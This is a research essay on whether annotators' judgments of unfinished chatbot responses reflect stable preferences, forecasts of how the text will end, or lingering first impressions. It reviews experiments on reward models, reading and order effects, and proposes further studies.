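One reply to the constructed-preference view is that people can have a real preference without giving the same answer every time. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, describe a person in a 1951 experiment who repeatedly decided whether to accept a gamble. The person always refused when the prize was 5 or 7 cents and always accepted when it was 16 cents. Between those amounts their answers varied, but they accepted more often as the prize rose. The full set of answers shows an orderly preference, though someone who saw only two of them might have thought the person had none.

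The 68% figure from the memory study is also compatible with weak preferences. If we ignore ties, people who favour one response 80% of the time will make the same choice twice in 68% of comparisons, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. But we would get the same figure if people had no preference in 64% of comparisons and a perfectly stable one in the other 36%. In the first case, a reward model could learn something from every comparison, while in the second, most of the data would be noise.

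A third round of answers wouldn't separate these possibilities, because under both, people would give the same answer all three times in 52% of comparisons. A fourth round would begin to separate them, because people who always lean 80% one way would split their answers evenly in about 15% of comparisons, and the mixed group would do so in 24%.

### A clear question may measure something stable

A second reply is that people may have stable answers to each question, even if different questions lead to different answers. Loomes and Pogrebna found this with gambles. When they inferred how much people valued each bet from repeated choices between the bet and various sums of money, the usual preference reversals largely disappeared. When the same people stated their values directly, the reversals returned. People were fairly consistent within each task, but the two tasks seemed to involve different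 ways of thinking.

If prefixes work the same way, the remedy is to ask a clearer question. "Which opening is more likely to lead to a good answer from this model?" and "Which opening is easier to follow so far?" might each get stable answers, even if "Which is better so far?" doesn't. The two sets of answers could also be useful together. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give the example of a lottery, where partial return shows that winning is better than losing and regret shows that buying the ticket was a mistake.

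Training can make answers more consistent, but it may do so by creating the preference it was meant to measure. Slovic reports that economists eventually eliminated preference reversals between bets with markets that used repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The obvious feedback for text annotators is to show them how each opening turned out. That would probably teach them to forecast the ending. This is useful if a developer wants forecasts, but it wouldn't show what the annotators meant by "better" before the training.

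Stable answers can also be wrong. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites research in which people judged assertive responses to be more factual than they were. An annotator might therefore choose "Pay it off" over "It depends on two numbers" every time, even when asked which is more accurate.

### No preference, or one preference per question?

To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to ask the same people the same question more than once, as well as different questions. They would also need to vary the order of the openings, because otherwise an annotator who always picks the one on the left would seem to have stable preferences.

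| What the researcher does | If people have no preference | If they have one weak preference | If they have one preference per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the question | Agreement is near chance | Agreement is above chance | Agreement is above chance |
| Rewords it but keeps the meaning | Agreement is near chance | Agreement is about the same as for a repeat | Agreement is about the same as for a repeat |
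| Asks about a different meaning of "better" | Agreement is near chance | Agreement is about the same as for a repeat | Answers change more often than for a repeat, and in a predictable direction |

Researchers could test whether people have separate preferences by completing the broken sentence in opening A without adding new content. If people do have them, A should gain more support as the better-written opening than as the one more likely to end well. If people have no preference, there is no reason for the edit to change their answers to one question more than the other.

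Rewording the question could also shift the answers in a consistent direction without changing its meaning, as seems to have happened with the reactor requests. In that case, specifying what "better" means wouldn't be enough, because the preference would depend on the particular words. A developer could average over several wordings, but would need to explain why the average deserves more trust than any one of them.

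The gambling student who made the same choice three times, and three times gave prices that contradicted it, is a clear example of one preference per question. Showing this pattern requires asking the same people both kinds of question more than once, and none of the studies of text and game paths did that. Dsouza and Kovatchev used two formats but didn't repeat either, the memory study repeated a single question, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked different people different questions.

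## Whether people imagine a continuation when they judge a part

The forecast view and the direct-judgment view disagree about whether annotators imagine a continuation when they judge unfinished text. If annotators judge only the words they see, a developer shouldn't use their answers to estimate how well a response will end. If they do imagine a continuation, the developer needs to know who they imagine writing it, because the ranking can depend on who finishes the text.

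The best evidence comes from simple games, where researchers can calculate what each position is worth.

### The car and the wall

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe two short clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car speeds towards the wall and the clip stops just before the crash. In the second, the car is about to crash but escapes with a scrape. They suspect most people would prefer the second clip.

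Partial return favours the speeding car, because it counts only the rewards within the clip:

partial return = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

Regret also counts where the clip starts and ends:

regret = V*(start) − [partial return + V*(end)]

V* is the reward someone would collect from a position by making the best decisions from then on. Suppose the penalty is 1 point for a scrape and 100 for a crash.

| | Speeding car | Escaping car |
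|---|---|---|
| V* at the start | 0 | −1 |
| Partial return | 0 | −1 |
| V* at the end | −100 | 0 |
| Regret | 100 | 0 |

Either measure can go into the logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry model. With partial return, the curve predicts that about 73% of people prefer the speeding car. With regret, where lower is better, it predicts that practically everyone prefers the escape. (This formula for regret assumes that luck plays no part. Where it does, Knox and colleagues compare each action with the best one available, so that a good decision doesn't count as a mistake because of bad luck.)

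Partial return is close to the direct-judgment view, since it adds up the reward within the clip. Regret includes an unusual forecast, which assumes a perfect driver after the clip ends. A response to the loan question gets its score only at the end, so every unfinished opening has a partial return of 0, and partial return predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either of two openings. The regret of an opening is the best score available from the prompt minus the opening's best-completion value, so ranking openings by regret is the same as ranking them by best-completion value.

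When two responses to the same prompt are both finished, nothing is left to forecast and the two measures give the same predictions. Comparisons of whole responses therefore can't show which measure annotators follow. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues make a similar point about most preference data for language models, which treats each response as a single decision.

### What people preferred in the delivery game

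Knox and colleagues tested both measures with a delivery game like the one that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later used. A van lost one point for each move, or two on brick roads, and earned 50 for reaching its destination. Roadblocks took away an extra point, and hitting a sheep took away 50 points and ended the game.

Participants learned the rules by driving on practice maps, then drove twice on the map used for the comparisons. Each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move paths and could answer "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell". The researchers treated "same" as an even split and left out the "can't tell" answers, so the results don't cover pairs that people couldn't rank.

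The researchers removed 58 of the 143 participants for doing badly on a test of the rules, and another 35 for preferring, at least once, hitting a sheep to avoiding one. That left 50 people, who gave 1,812 preferences over 1,245 different pairs. The researchers had deliberately included many pairs on which partial return and regret disagree.

They scored each model by its loss, the average of −log(the probability that the model gave to the person's answer), so lower is better. The last column shows the constant probability that would produce each loss.

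| Model | Loss | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Start, partial return and end, with fitted weights | 0.548 | 58% |

Regret improved on chance by about 1.6 times as much as partial return did, but most of the loss remained. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because no model can get below 0.693 on a "same" answer and people are bound to waver between nearly equal paths. But the model with fitted weights did better using the same three quantities as regret, so regret must also weight them wrongly.

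With the weight on partial return set to 1, the fitted weights were 0.94 on the end position and −0.53 on the start. Both would be 0 if people judged by partial return alone, and they would be 1 and −1 if people judged by regret. So people cared about where a path ended almost as much as about the points along the way, and gave the start about half the weight that regret requires. Openings of a response to the same prompt all start from the same place, so of the two positions, only the end matters when comparing them.

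A simpler check supports this. When Knox and colleagues looked only at pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the path that improved the van's position more, with a correlation of about 0.3.

These results rule out that people only added up the points in each clip, but they don't show that people imagined the rest of the drive. The destination was visible on the map, and someone who just liked seeing the van get closer to it would have made many of the same choices as someone who planned the whole route. Knox and colleagues designed the game so that bad moves were easy to spot but the best route was hard to work out, which makes it more likely that people used a simple rule like this.

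The results also don't show what kind of driver people had in mind. V* assumes a perfect driver, but an ordinary driver would also tend to do better from a better position. The bootstrapped return uses the person's own estimate of what will follow, so it doesn't assume a particular kind of driver.

Marklund and Van Roy point to another sign that people look ahead. Christiano and colleagues fitted a reward model to choices between video clips, assuming that people used partial return, and the learned rewards seemed to include rewards that people expected after the clip. How to model these choices is still an open question. *SP3O* (2026) describes a training method that lies between partial return and regret, on the grounds that viewers may be able to work out what would happen after a clip.

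### Why the wrong assumption matters

A developer who misreads these choices can end up training the wrong behaviour. With sets of roughly 18 to 90 human preferences, Knox and colleagues obtained near-perfect driving more often when they assumed regret than when they assumed partial return. With larger sets, both assumptions led to near-perfect driving, but partial return did so only after the researchers collected a second batch of comparisons designed to help it. With the first batch alone, it produced driving worse than random moves.

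Under partial return, the first batch of pairs couldn't determine the reward for each move. The two paths in each pair had the same number of ordinary moves, so adding 2 points to the reward for every move would raise both partial returns equally and change no prediction. But it would also turn a 1-point penalty per move into a 1-point gain, making it best to keep driving forever.

If a developer uses comparisons of equally long prefixes to learn a reward for each token, and assumes people judge by partial return, the comparisons also can't determine whether an extra token should raise or lower the total reward. The trained model could therefore learn to ramble.

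### The same step from a bad dog and a good dog

People playing the delivery game weren't told anything about the driver's habits. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) told people about a learner's habits before asking them to judge its behaviour. Participants trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. They were told that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and saw examples of what that meant.

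After each step, participants rated it on a slider from −50 (punishments such as scolding) to 50 (praise and treats). Each dog took its usual route in the first two rounds and the "alright" route in the third. The researchers compared the ratings of the first step in the third round.

| Dog | Usual route | Mean rating of the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Straight through the green squares | 9.8 | 24 |
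| Alright | Around the green squares, but not the shortest way | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | The shortest way around the green squares | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step from a bad dog and punish it from the others. Neither partial return nor regret can explain this, because both give the step the same value whichever dog takes it. MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people compare a step with what they expect from the learner:

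advantage = Q(step) − V(usual behaviour)

Q is the total reward expected if the dog takes this step and then behaves as usual, and V is the total expected if it behaves as usual from the start. Taking the longer way around the green squares is better than usual for a bad dog but worse than usual for a good one.

The explanation fits only part of the data. An alright dog that takes its usual route has an advantage of zero, so people should have left the slider near the middle. Instead, they gave this dog the lowest average rating, although the difference from the good dog wasn't statistically reliable. They may have compared each dog both with its past behaviour and with the instruction to take the fastest route.

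The ratings may also have been a teaching strategy. A trainer might reward a bad dog's mediocre step to encourage it. The rating would then reflect what the trainer wanted the dog to learn rather than how good they thought the step was. Annotators can do this too. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which people who believed their answers would train a system sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it a norm.

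Even if the ratings were sincere, people could have compared the step with the one they remembered from earlier rounds, without thinking about the rest of the route. So the experiment is good evidence that expectations about the learner affect ratings, but weaker evidence that people look ahead.

If annotators imagine a continuation when they judge a part, their scores on a scale will depend on what they expect from the writer. An adequate opening might get 70 from someone who expects rambling and 50 from someone who expects excellence. Comparing two openings by the same writer is safer, because the same expectation applies to both and cancels out, leaving the difference in how that writer would continue each one.

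### What readers of text expect

The players in these experiments knew the goal and the rules, could see the whole map and had only a few moves to consider. Someone reading half an answer about a loan may not know what a good answer would contain, how the writer usually writes or which of countless endings will follow. That makes forecasting harder, so annotators may rely on what they can see instead. But people have far more experience of how texts continue than the players had of delivery vans, so text might prompt more forecasting than the games did.

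Readers seem to adjust their expectations to the supposed writer. Chládková, Svoboda and Filip (2026), in *Who Wrote the Story?*, asked 38 Czech speakers to read two stories. The researchers told them AI had written one, although people had written both. A quarter of the sentences ended with a word that made no sense. The researchers measured the N400, a brain response that peaks about 0.4 seconds after a word and is larger when the word is unexpected or doesn't fit. The nonsensical words produced a smaller N400 in the story labelled as AI-written.

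Chládková and colleagues conclude that readers predict less actively when they think AI wrote the text. Another possibility is that readers expected more nonsense from AI. Either way, their expectations depended on who they thought the writer was. But readers could expect a particular word without forecasting whether an answer will end well, which is much harder.

Annotators also judge responses they haven't finished reading. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) reports that annotators skipped an average of 21.7 words in the responses they rejected and 15.6 in those they chose, mostly towards the end. They may have predicted that the rest of a bad response would be no better, or they may have found a flaw so serious that the rest didn't matter.

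Some researchers try to prevent forecasting through their instructions. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), raters compared responses that sometimes began mid-sentence and were told to judge only the visible text, without guessing which system had written it. These instructions make the task clear, but people may not be able to suppress their expectations.

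### Reputation without forecasting

The obvious test is to show people the same opening and vary what they believe about the writer. No published study seems to have done this while asking people which of two unfinished texts is better. Several studies have varied the supposed author of a finished text, and they show why the test needs care.

In *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals, 2025), 556 people judged passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and versions generated by GPT-4. The passages had correct author labels, false ones or none, and people favoured those labelled as human. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), one participant said they rated a report highly because a person had written it without AI. These readers had the whole text, so the label can't have affected them by changing how they expected the text to end.

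The effect doesn't always appear. In *Know Your Author* (2026), short stories got an average rating of 4.72 with a human label, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with no label, but these differences were small enough to be due to chance. An experiment on unfinished text still has to allow for the fact that a writer's reputation may change how people see the words already written.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

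Researchers could show people openings A and B of the loan answer and tell them that the same writer wrote both and will finish both. One group would hear that the writer is strong, and another that the writer is weak. As in the dog experiment, each group would first see examples of the writer's work, in this case finished answers to other questions.

The study should use openings whose relative value depends on the writer's skill. In the earlier example, A always led to an answer worth 4, while B averaged 4.8 with a careful writer and 0 with a careless one. People who forecast should therefore favour B when the writer is careful and A when the writer is careless. People who judge only the words should choose the same opening in both groups. The researchers would first need to collect real completions from both writers to check that the better opening changes with the writer.

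The writer's reputation could produce the same switch. "It depends on two numbers" may sound wise from an expert and evasive from a beginner, even to a reader who isn't thinking about the ending. The researchers could address this by describing the writer of the openings separately from the person who will finish them.

| What the researchers change | If people judge only the words | If people forecast | If the author's reputation sways people |
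|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the openings | No change | No change | Choices may change |
| Who will finish them | No change | B gains support with a strong finisher | No change |

Varying who finishes the text is the cleaner test, because it can't change the meaning of the words already written. A control group would compare finished answers and hear the same descriptions of who wrote the second half. Suppose describing the finisher as strong raises support for B by 25 percentage points among people who see only the openings, and by 5 points among people who see the finished answers. The 5 points can't come from forecasting, so the best estimate of the forecasting effect is 20 points.

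The experiment would need to be much larger than the delivery study. If each person makes one choice, researchers would need nearly 400 people per group to reliably detect a rise from 50% to 60%, and about twice as many per group if they also subtract the effect in finished answers.

Telling people who will finish the text may prompt them to think about the ending. If their choices still didn't depend on the finisher, that would be strong evidence against forecasting. If their choices did depend on the finisher, that would show only that people can forecast when given a reason to. Ordinary annotators usually don't know who will finish the text, so another group should be told nothing about the writer and asked only "which is better so far?"

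Afterwards, the people in this group could estimate how likely each opening was to end well. If they usually chose the opening they thought more likely to end well, that would be consistent with forecasting, but they might also have adjusted their estimates to justify their choices. The researchers could reduce this problem by having half the group make estimates first, for pairs of openings other than the ones they later choose between. Those estimates would show whether each person generally expects a careful or a careless writer, and the researchers could check whether people who expect a careful writer choose B more often.

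## How early impressions relate to the final verdict

People who like the opening of an answer often like the finished answer too. This has two possible explanations, and only one gives a developer reason to trust early impressions.

The first is that an opening is evidence of how good the finished answer will be. A writer who begins the loan answer by naming the two numbers that matter probably understands loans, so the rest is likely to be good. The opening is also part of the finished answer, so its merits and faults still count at the end. In that case, early impressions predict the final verdict because they reflect the quality of the text, and a developer can use them to estimate it.

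The other explanation is that readers fail to revise their early impressions. Someone who likes the opening may read the rest generously, overlook its mistakes or stop reading. The early impression then causes the final verdict, even if the ending is poor. A developer who chose openings by these impressions would get higher ratings without producing better answers.

Early and final judgments could agree at a high rate whether or not readers properly revise their opinions as they read. The difference shows when a good opening leads to a bad ending, because readers who don't revise properly will still rate the text higher than it deserves.

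### Readers interpret a text before it is complete

Readers interpret a text almost word by word and often predict what comes next, so they may have to revise their interpretation as they read on.

*Incremental interpretation at verbs* (Altmann and Kamide, 1999) showed this by tracking people's eyes while they listened to sentences. In one picture, a boy sat on the floor with a cake, a toy train, a toy car and a balloon. Half of the 24 participants heard "the boy will eat the cake" and the others heard "the boy will move the cake". Only the cake was edible, but the boy could have moved any of the objects. Each participant saw 16 such pictures, with both kinds of verb, and judged whether each sentence could apply to its picture.

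After "eat", people first began to look at the cake on average 85 milliseconds before the speaker started to say "cake". After "move", they began 127 milliseconds after the speaker started the word. Since preparing an eye movement can take up to 200 milliseconds, people must often have picked out the cake while still hearing "eat".

The task may have encouraged people to guess ahead, so Altmann and Kamide repeated the experiment with 24 new participants who had no question to answer and no instruction to attend to the sentences. Everyone was slower, but the difference remained. People looked at the cake before hearing its name on 32% of trials after "eat" and 18% after "move".

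Psycholinguists often measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | the words before it)

Suppose that after "the boy will eat the", the chance of "cake" is 1 in 4 and the chance of "balloon" is 1 in 1,024. Their surprisals are 2 and 10 bits. Words with higher surprisal generally take longer to read, and a language model can supply the probabilities. But surprisal measures how unexpected a word is, not how good. For example, a cliché and the tenth repetition of a sentence both have low surprisal.

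An earlier experiment that Altmann and Kamide describe comes closer to a judgment of a prefix. People read short passages one word at a time and judged at each word whether the passage still made sense. In one passage, Andrea wrote a card for a politician and then "sent a little rattle". People judged that "rattle" didn't make sense on 30% of trials, compared with 5% when the card was for an infant.

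Readers can reject an unfinished text because of what they expect it to say, and the next few words can prove them wrong. In the passage about the politician and the rattle, people seem to have assumed that the rattle was for the politician. The text so far contained no mistake and hadn't mentioned a recipient. It went on to say that the rattle was for the politician's baby, which made the sentence sensible.

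### Misreadings that survive the correction

A reader's first interpretation may persist even after later words prove it wrong. The best evidence comes from garden-path sentences, which lead readers towards one structure and then turn out to have another. In "While Bill hunted the deer ran into the woods", most readers first take the deer to be what Bill hunted. But "ran" needs a subject, and the only candidate is the deer. The sentence therefore means that Bill was hunting something unspecified while the deer ran into the woods.

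In *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger*, Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues (2001) asked students "Did Bill hunt the deer?" after sentences such as "While Bill hunted the deer ran into the woods." The correct answer is no, because the sentence doesn't state that he did. But someone might reasonably guess that a hunter near a deer is hunting it, so the researchers also used sentences that allowed the same guess without the misleading structure, such as "While Bill hunted the pheasant the deer ran into the woods." They also varied how long the misreading could last, by adding "that was brown and graceful" after "the deer", and how plausible it was, by having the deer pace in a zoo instead of running into the woods.

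One group of 36 students saw the words one at a time, and another 36 read whole sentences at their own pace. The table gives the percentage who wrongly answered yes.

| Sentence | Description of the deer | Words shown one at a time | Whole sentence shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden path, deer runs into the woods | No | 44% | 29% |
| Garden path, deer runs into the woods | Yes | 51% | 44% |
| Garden path, deer paces in the zoo | No | 20% | 11% |
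| Garden path, deer paces in the zoo | Yes | 44% | 31% |
| Bill hunts a pheasant | No | 21% | 11% |
| Bill hunts a pheasant | Yes | 31% | 16% |

Readers kept the misreading more often when it was plausible and when they had held it for longer. Students who got the answer wrong were about as confident as those who got it right.

These students may never have noticed that anything was wrong, so a further experiment tested this with 24 students. They read sentences about a man called Harry, who was chewing when a steak fell to the floor. When asked whether the steak had fallen, only 8% to 15% answered wrongly after garden-path versions, so they had worked out the second half of the sentence. Yet 51% to 73% also answered that Harry had chewed the steak. Many of them were probably guessing, because about half gave the same answer when the clauses came in an order that misled nobody.

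Christianson and colleagues ruled out guessing with verbs such as "dress". In "While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed", Anna can only have been dressing herself, because that is what "dressed" means when it has no object. In an experiment with 16 students, 57% of answers to questions like "Did Anna dress the baby?" were wrong. With a comma after the verb, which prevents the misreading, only 12% were wrong. Both versions had the same words and the same correct meaning, so the difference must come from how readers reached that meaning.

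Christianson and colleagues concluded that readers often stop at an interpretation that seems good enough, before they have fully repaired the structure. Slattery, Sturt and colleagues (2013) used eye tracking to look for the cause in *Lingering misinterpretations of garden path sentences arise from competing syntactic representations*, and reached a somewhat different answer: the old structure stays in the mind and competes with the new one. On either account, an early interpretation still affects the final one after the text has contradicted it.

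These experiments overstate the problem for annotators in some ways. The students couldn't reread a sentence, while annotators usually can. The sentences were designed to mislead, and a chatbot would normally include the comma. The students were also reporting who did what, not judging whether a text was good.

The same thing seems to happen with longer texts, though. Christianson and colleagues cite several studies in which readers kept relying on an early statement that the text later corrected. A user who reads the false claim about tax-deductible interest and then its correction may therefore still partly believe the claim. That gives an annotator a reason to penalize the finished answer for the original error, even though the answer corrects it.

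### Whether the first part or the last part counts for more

The order in which people receive information can also affect their final verdict, even when they have understood the information correctly. Psychologists call this a primacy effect when earlier information has more influence and a recency effect when later information does.

The classic demonstration of primacy is Solomon Asch's 1946 experiment. One group heard that a person was intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn and envious. Another group heard the same words in reverse, the order LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects* uses to illustrate the effect. People formed a better impression when the good traits came first. If the opening of a text works the same way, a reader will think better of an answer about a loan that gives sound advice and then rambles than of one that rambles before giving the same advice.

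Attempts to replicate this kind of result have had mixed success. *Forming impressions of personality*, an entry in FORRT's online record of replications, lists three attempts for Asch's paper. Two had mixed results and one failed. The failed attempt tested a different claim in the paper, that the word "warm" affects impressions more than other traits do, so it isn't evidence against the effect of order. People typically rate someone who is "fun, witty, and vicious" more favourably than someone who is "vicious, witty, and fun", and *The Primacy Effect in Impression Formation* (Sullivan, 2019), one of the two attempts with mixed results, found a small effect of this kind.

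Sullivan also tested whether people give the first words more weight because they expect speakers to put the most important information first, and found no evidence that this explains the effect for traits. That expectation would be sensible when reading a chatbot's answer, where the first sentence often contains the recommendation.

*Matters Order* (2019) reports a strong primacy effect in three preregistered experiments with nearly 900 people. The experiments measured people's reactions indirectly, for example with a word-sorting task, instead of asking for their opinions. But in *There is no primacy effect in interpersonal perception* (2020), people judged how others actually behaved in a series of situations, and their overall impressions were more closely related to their judgments of the later situations than to those of the earlier ones.

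The kind of material may explain the difference. A list of adjectives is vague, so the first few can change how people interpret the rest. "Critical" suggests good judgment in an intelligent person and spite in an envious one. Real behaviour is less open to interpretation, and later observations add new facts. An answer about a loan is probably somewhere in between. An early impression could easily affect whether a reader finds the tone friendly or condescending, but it is less likely to affect whether they notice that a sum is wrong.

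### How asking early can change the final answer

In 1992, the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed a model that predicts when each kind of order effect will occur. Their belief-adjustment model matters here because one of the things it depends on is when someone asks for the judgment. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) gives the formula for updating a belief after each new piece of evidence:

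new belief = old belief + w × (s − R)

Beliefs run from 0 to 1. The strength of the new evidence, s, is how favourable it would seem on its own, from −1 to 1. R is a reference point, which is 0 in the version used here. The weight w equals the old belief for unfavourable evidence and 1 minus the old belief for favourable evidence. The same unfavourable evidence therefore lowers a high opinion more than a low one, and the same favourable evidence raises a high opinion less.

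Suppose an annotator starts with a belief of 0.5 that an answer is good. A strong opening, with a strength of 0.6, raises the belief to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. A weak ending, with a strength of −0.6, then lowers it to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.32. If the weak part comes first, the belief falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.68. The same two parts produce very different verdicts depending on their order, because the later part has more influence.

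An annotator who gives only one judgment at the end can combine the two parts first and then adjust their belief once. If they average the strengths, a strong part and a weak part cancel out and the belief stays at 0.5.

| Opening | Ending | Final belief if the annotator rates after each part | Final belief if the annotator rates once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Strong | Weak | 0.32 | 0.50 |
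| Weak | Strong | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Weak | Weak | 0.08 | 0.20 |

When the annotator rates once, changing either the opening or the ending from weak to strong adds 0.30 to the final belief. When they rate after each part, changing the ending adds 0.60 and changing the opening adds only 0.24, so asking about the opening has reduced its effect on the final belief.

The real difference could be larger. Hogarth and Einhorn expected that people who judge something short and simple only once, at the end, would start from the first item and adjust too little, so early items would count most (primacy). If people were asked for a judgment after each item, later items would count most instead (recency). With complicated material, they expected people to update as they went along, even unasked, so an early question would make less difference. A long answer about a loan may be complicated enough for people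 to do this.

Experiments support parts of the model. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found recency effects when pieces of evidence conflicted, even after people were trained to do the task. The effects were larger when the conflict was stronger, as the formula predicts. With strengths of 0.6 and −0.6, the two orders give results 0.36 apart, but with strengths of 0.2 and −0.2 the results are 0.04 apart. Recency also appears in work with AI systems. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites research in which people gave disproportionate weight to the most recent outcome.

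Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues explain in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment* that the model also predicts the same bad news will do more damage to a higher opinion. In the example, the weak ending lowers the opinion of an answer by 0.48 after a strong opening, but by only 0.12 after a weak one. A reader who forgives a bad ending because they liked the beginning would show the opposite pattern.

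An early question could also make people stick to their first answer. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes a study in which students played the part of jurors, and the tentative verdicts they gave partway through affected their final ones. People may not like to contradict themselves, or may look for evidence that they were right the first time. (Jurors who tend to acquit would also do so both times, which is why the clearest test is to compare people who gave a tentative verdict with people who didn't.)

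Asking annotators about a response's opening could push their final verdict in either direction, by drawing their attention to what has changed since or by committing them to what they have already said. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is stronger for chatbot responses. Until someone does, researchers who ask the same annotators for both judgments can't assume that the final one is what they would have gotten without the early question.

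### How much annotators read before they choose

A reader who skips the end of a response can't use it to revise their judgment, so the opening would count for more even if they were willing to change their mind.

*Tracing How Annotators Think* examines how often this happens in ordinary preference annotation. The researchers took 1,000 pairs of chatbot responses from an existing dataset and recruited 300 people online to choose the more helpful response. Each person judged ten pairs, and three people judged each pair. All the text stayed blurred until a participant moved the mouse over it. The researchers recorded where the mouse went and how long it stayed there to estimate which words each person had read.

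Participants skipped more words in rejected responses than in chosen ones (21.7 against 15.6), even though rejected responses were slightly shorter on average (130 words against 142). They rarely skipped words near the beginning of a response but skipped more as it went on, especially in responses they later rejected. The researchers conclude that annotators often form their judgment in the middle of the text.

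On average, participants hovered over 55% of the words in a response for at least 0.16 seconds. They may have read the others too, since readers normally pass very quickly over words like "a" and "the".

Agreement between annotators was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If annotators pick each side about equally often, two of them agree about 62% of the time. People in the small memory study agreed with their own earlier choices not much more often, 68% of the time after three days.

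The data don't suggest that skipping text caused the disagreement between annotators. Pairs who agreed had covered 58% of the words on average, and pairs who disagreed had covered 57%. Annotators who reread something were more likely to agree with others, while those who went back and forth between the two responses were more likely to disagree, probably because they found the choice hard.

Both explanations from the start of this section can account for the lack of a link between skipping and disagreement. If openings carry information, someone who stops early has usually seen enough to reach the same verdict as someone who reads to the end. If readers fail to revise their first impressions, the two will also agree, because reading the rest won't change the verdict. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to look at responses that get better or worse near the end, which the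 study didn't single out.

People also read unevenly when they can see all the text. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, used webcams to estimate where 59 online workers were looking as they questioned chatbots and judged the replies. On average, the workers paid more attention to the early part of a reply, but their habits varied a great deal. Some read steadily to the end, some stopped partway and went back over what they had already seen, and some barely read the reply. When two replies were side by side, people concentrated on the opening words of the one on the right, but on a slightly later part of the one on the left.

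How people read is related to what they choose. Reward models given only the text were about 55% accurate at predicting which of two replies a worker would prefer. Accuracy rose to 64% when Chang and colleagues used the worker's gaze and mouse movements. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025), a laboratory study with more precise equipment, also found that its 24 participants read preferred and rejected responses differently.

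These findings mean some of the whole-text preferences in existing datasets are partly prefix preferences. Suppose an annotator reads all of one loan answer but only the first two-thirds of the other. The dataset will record a preference between two finished responses, although the annotator compared a finished response with an unfinished one. If the unread part corrected a false claim about tax, the reward model will learn from a verdict reached without seeing the correction. Such partial reading may also be one reason a reward model trained on finished responses can tell good openings from bad ones at all.

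Coherence is harder to measure when annotators judge whole texts by their openings, because their prefix preferences will then agree more closely with their whole-text preferences. A developer might take this agreement as evidence that early scores predict the quality of finished answers, when it shows only that annotators didn't read the endings.

*Tracing How Annotators Think* can't establish how large this problem is, because it doesn't show whether early impressions caused the final choices. Participants may have decided against a response and then stopped reading it, as the researchers suspect. But they may have found a response tedious, skimmed the rest and decided later. A good response might also have kept their attention until the end even if they hadn't decided yet.

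The chosen response may have fewer skipped words partly because people had already chosen it. Participants went back to the response they chose in 38% of cases and to the one they rejected in 25%, and those who reread anything usually finished with their choice, apparently to check it. Each return gave them another chance to uncover words they had missed.

The mouse interface probably encouraged skipping as well. Participants in a pilot study complained mainly that it slowed their reading, and having to uncover a text bit by bit gives people more reason to stop early. The figure of 21.7 words may therefore be higher than it would be in normal annotation work, though some workers in the webcam study also stopped partway through replies they could see in full.

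The researchers suggest that developers could encourage annotators to finish both responses by asking them questions about the later parts. If only a random half of the annotators had to answer these questions, any difference between the two halves' preferences would show how much the unread endings matter.

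## Whether judgments of finished texts can supply scores for prefixes

Developers may be able to collect judgments of finished responses only and use them to calculate a score for every prefix. Annotators would get a clearer question and wouldn't have to guess who finishes the text, and developers could use the large sets of whole-text preferences they already have. The forecast view supports this proposal because it derives a prefix's value from its completions, but an ordinary reward model doesn't calculate prefix scores this way.

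### Why an ordinary reward model's prefix scores can be arbitrary

The usual reward model produces a number at every token, but its training uses only the last one. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, training tries to reduce this loss:

loss = −log σ(r(w) − r(l))

Here σ is the logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry model. The loss is small when w scores well above l. The scores at earlier tokens don't appear in the formula, so they can change without affecting the loss.

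Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that when a scoring model is trained only on judgments of finished texts, its scores for prefixes can take any value. They treat a text's score as a running total of its tokens' contributions, and the judgments fix only the final total. Suppose a three-token response has a total of 3. Its tokens could contribute 1, 1 and 1, or 0, 0 and 3, or 50, −60 and 13. The score after two tokens would then be 2, 0 or −10, and the training data doesn't favour any of these. If the contributions were 0, 0 and 3, a system that chose tokens by their prefix scores would get no guidance until the last token.

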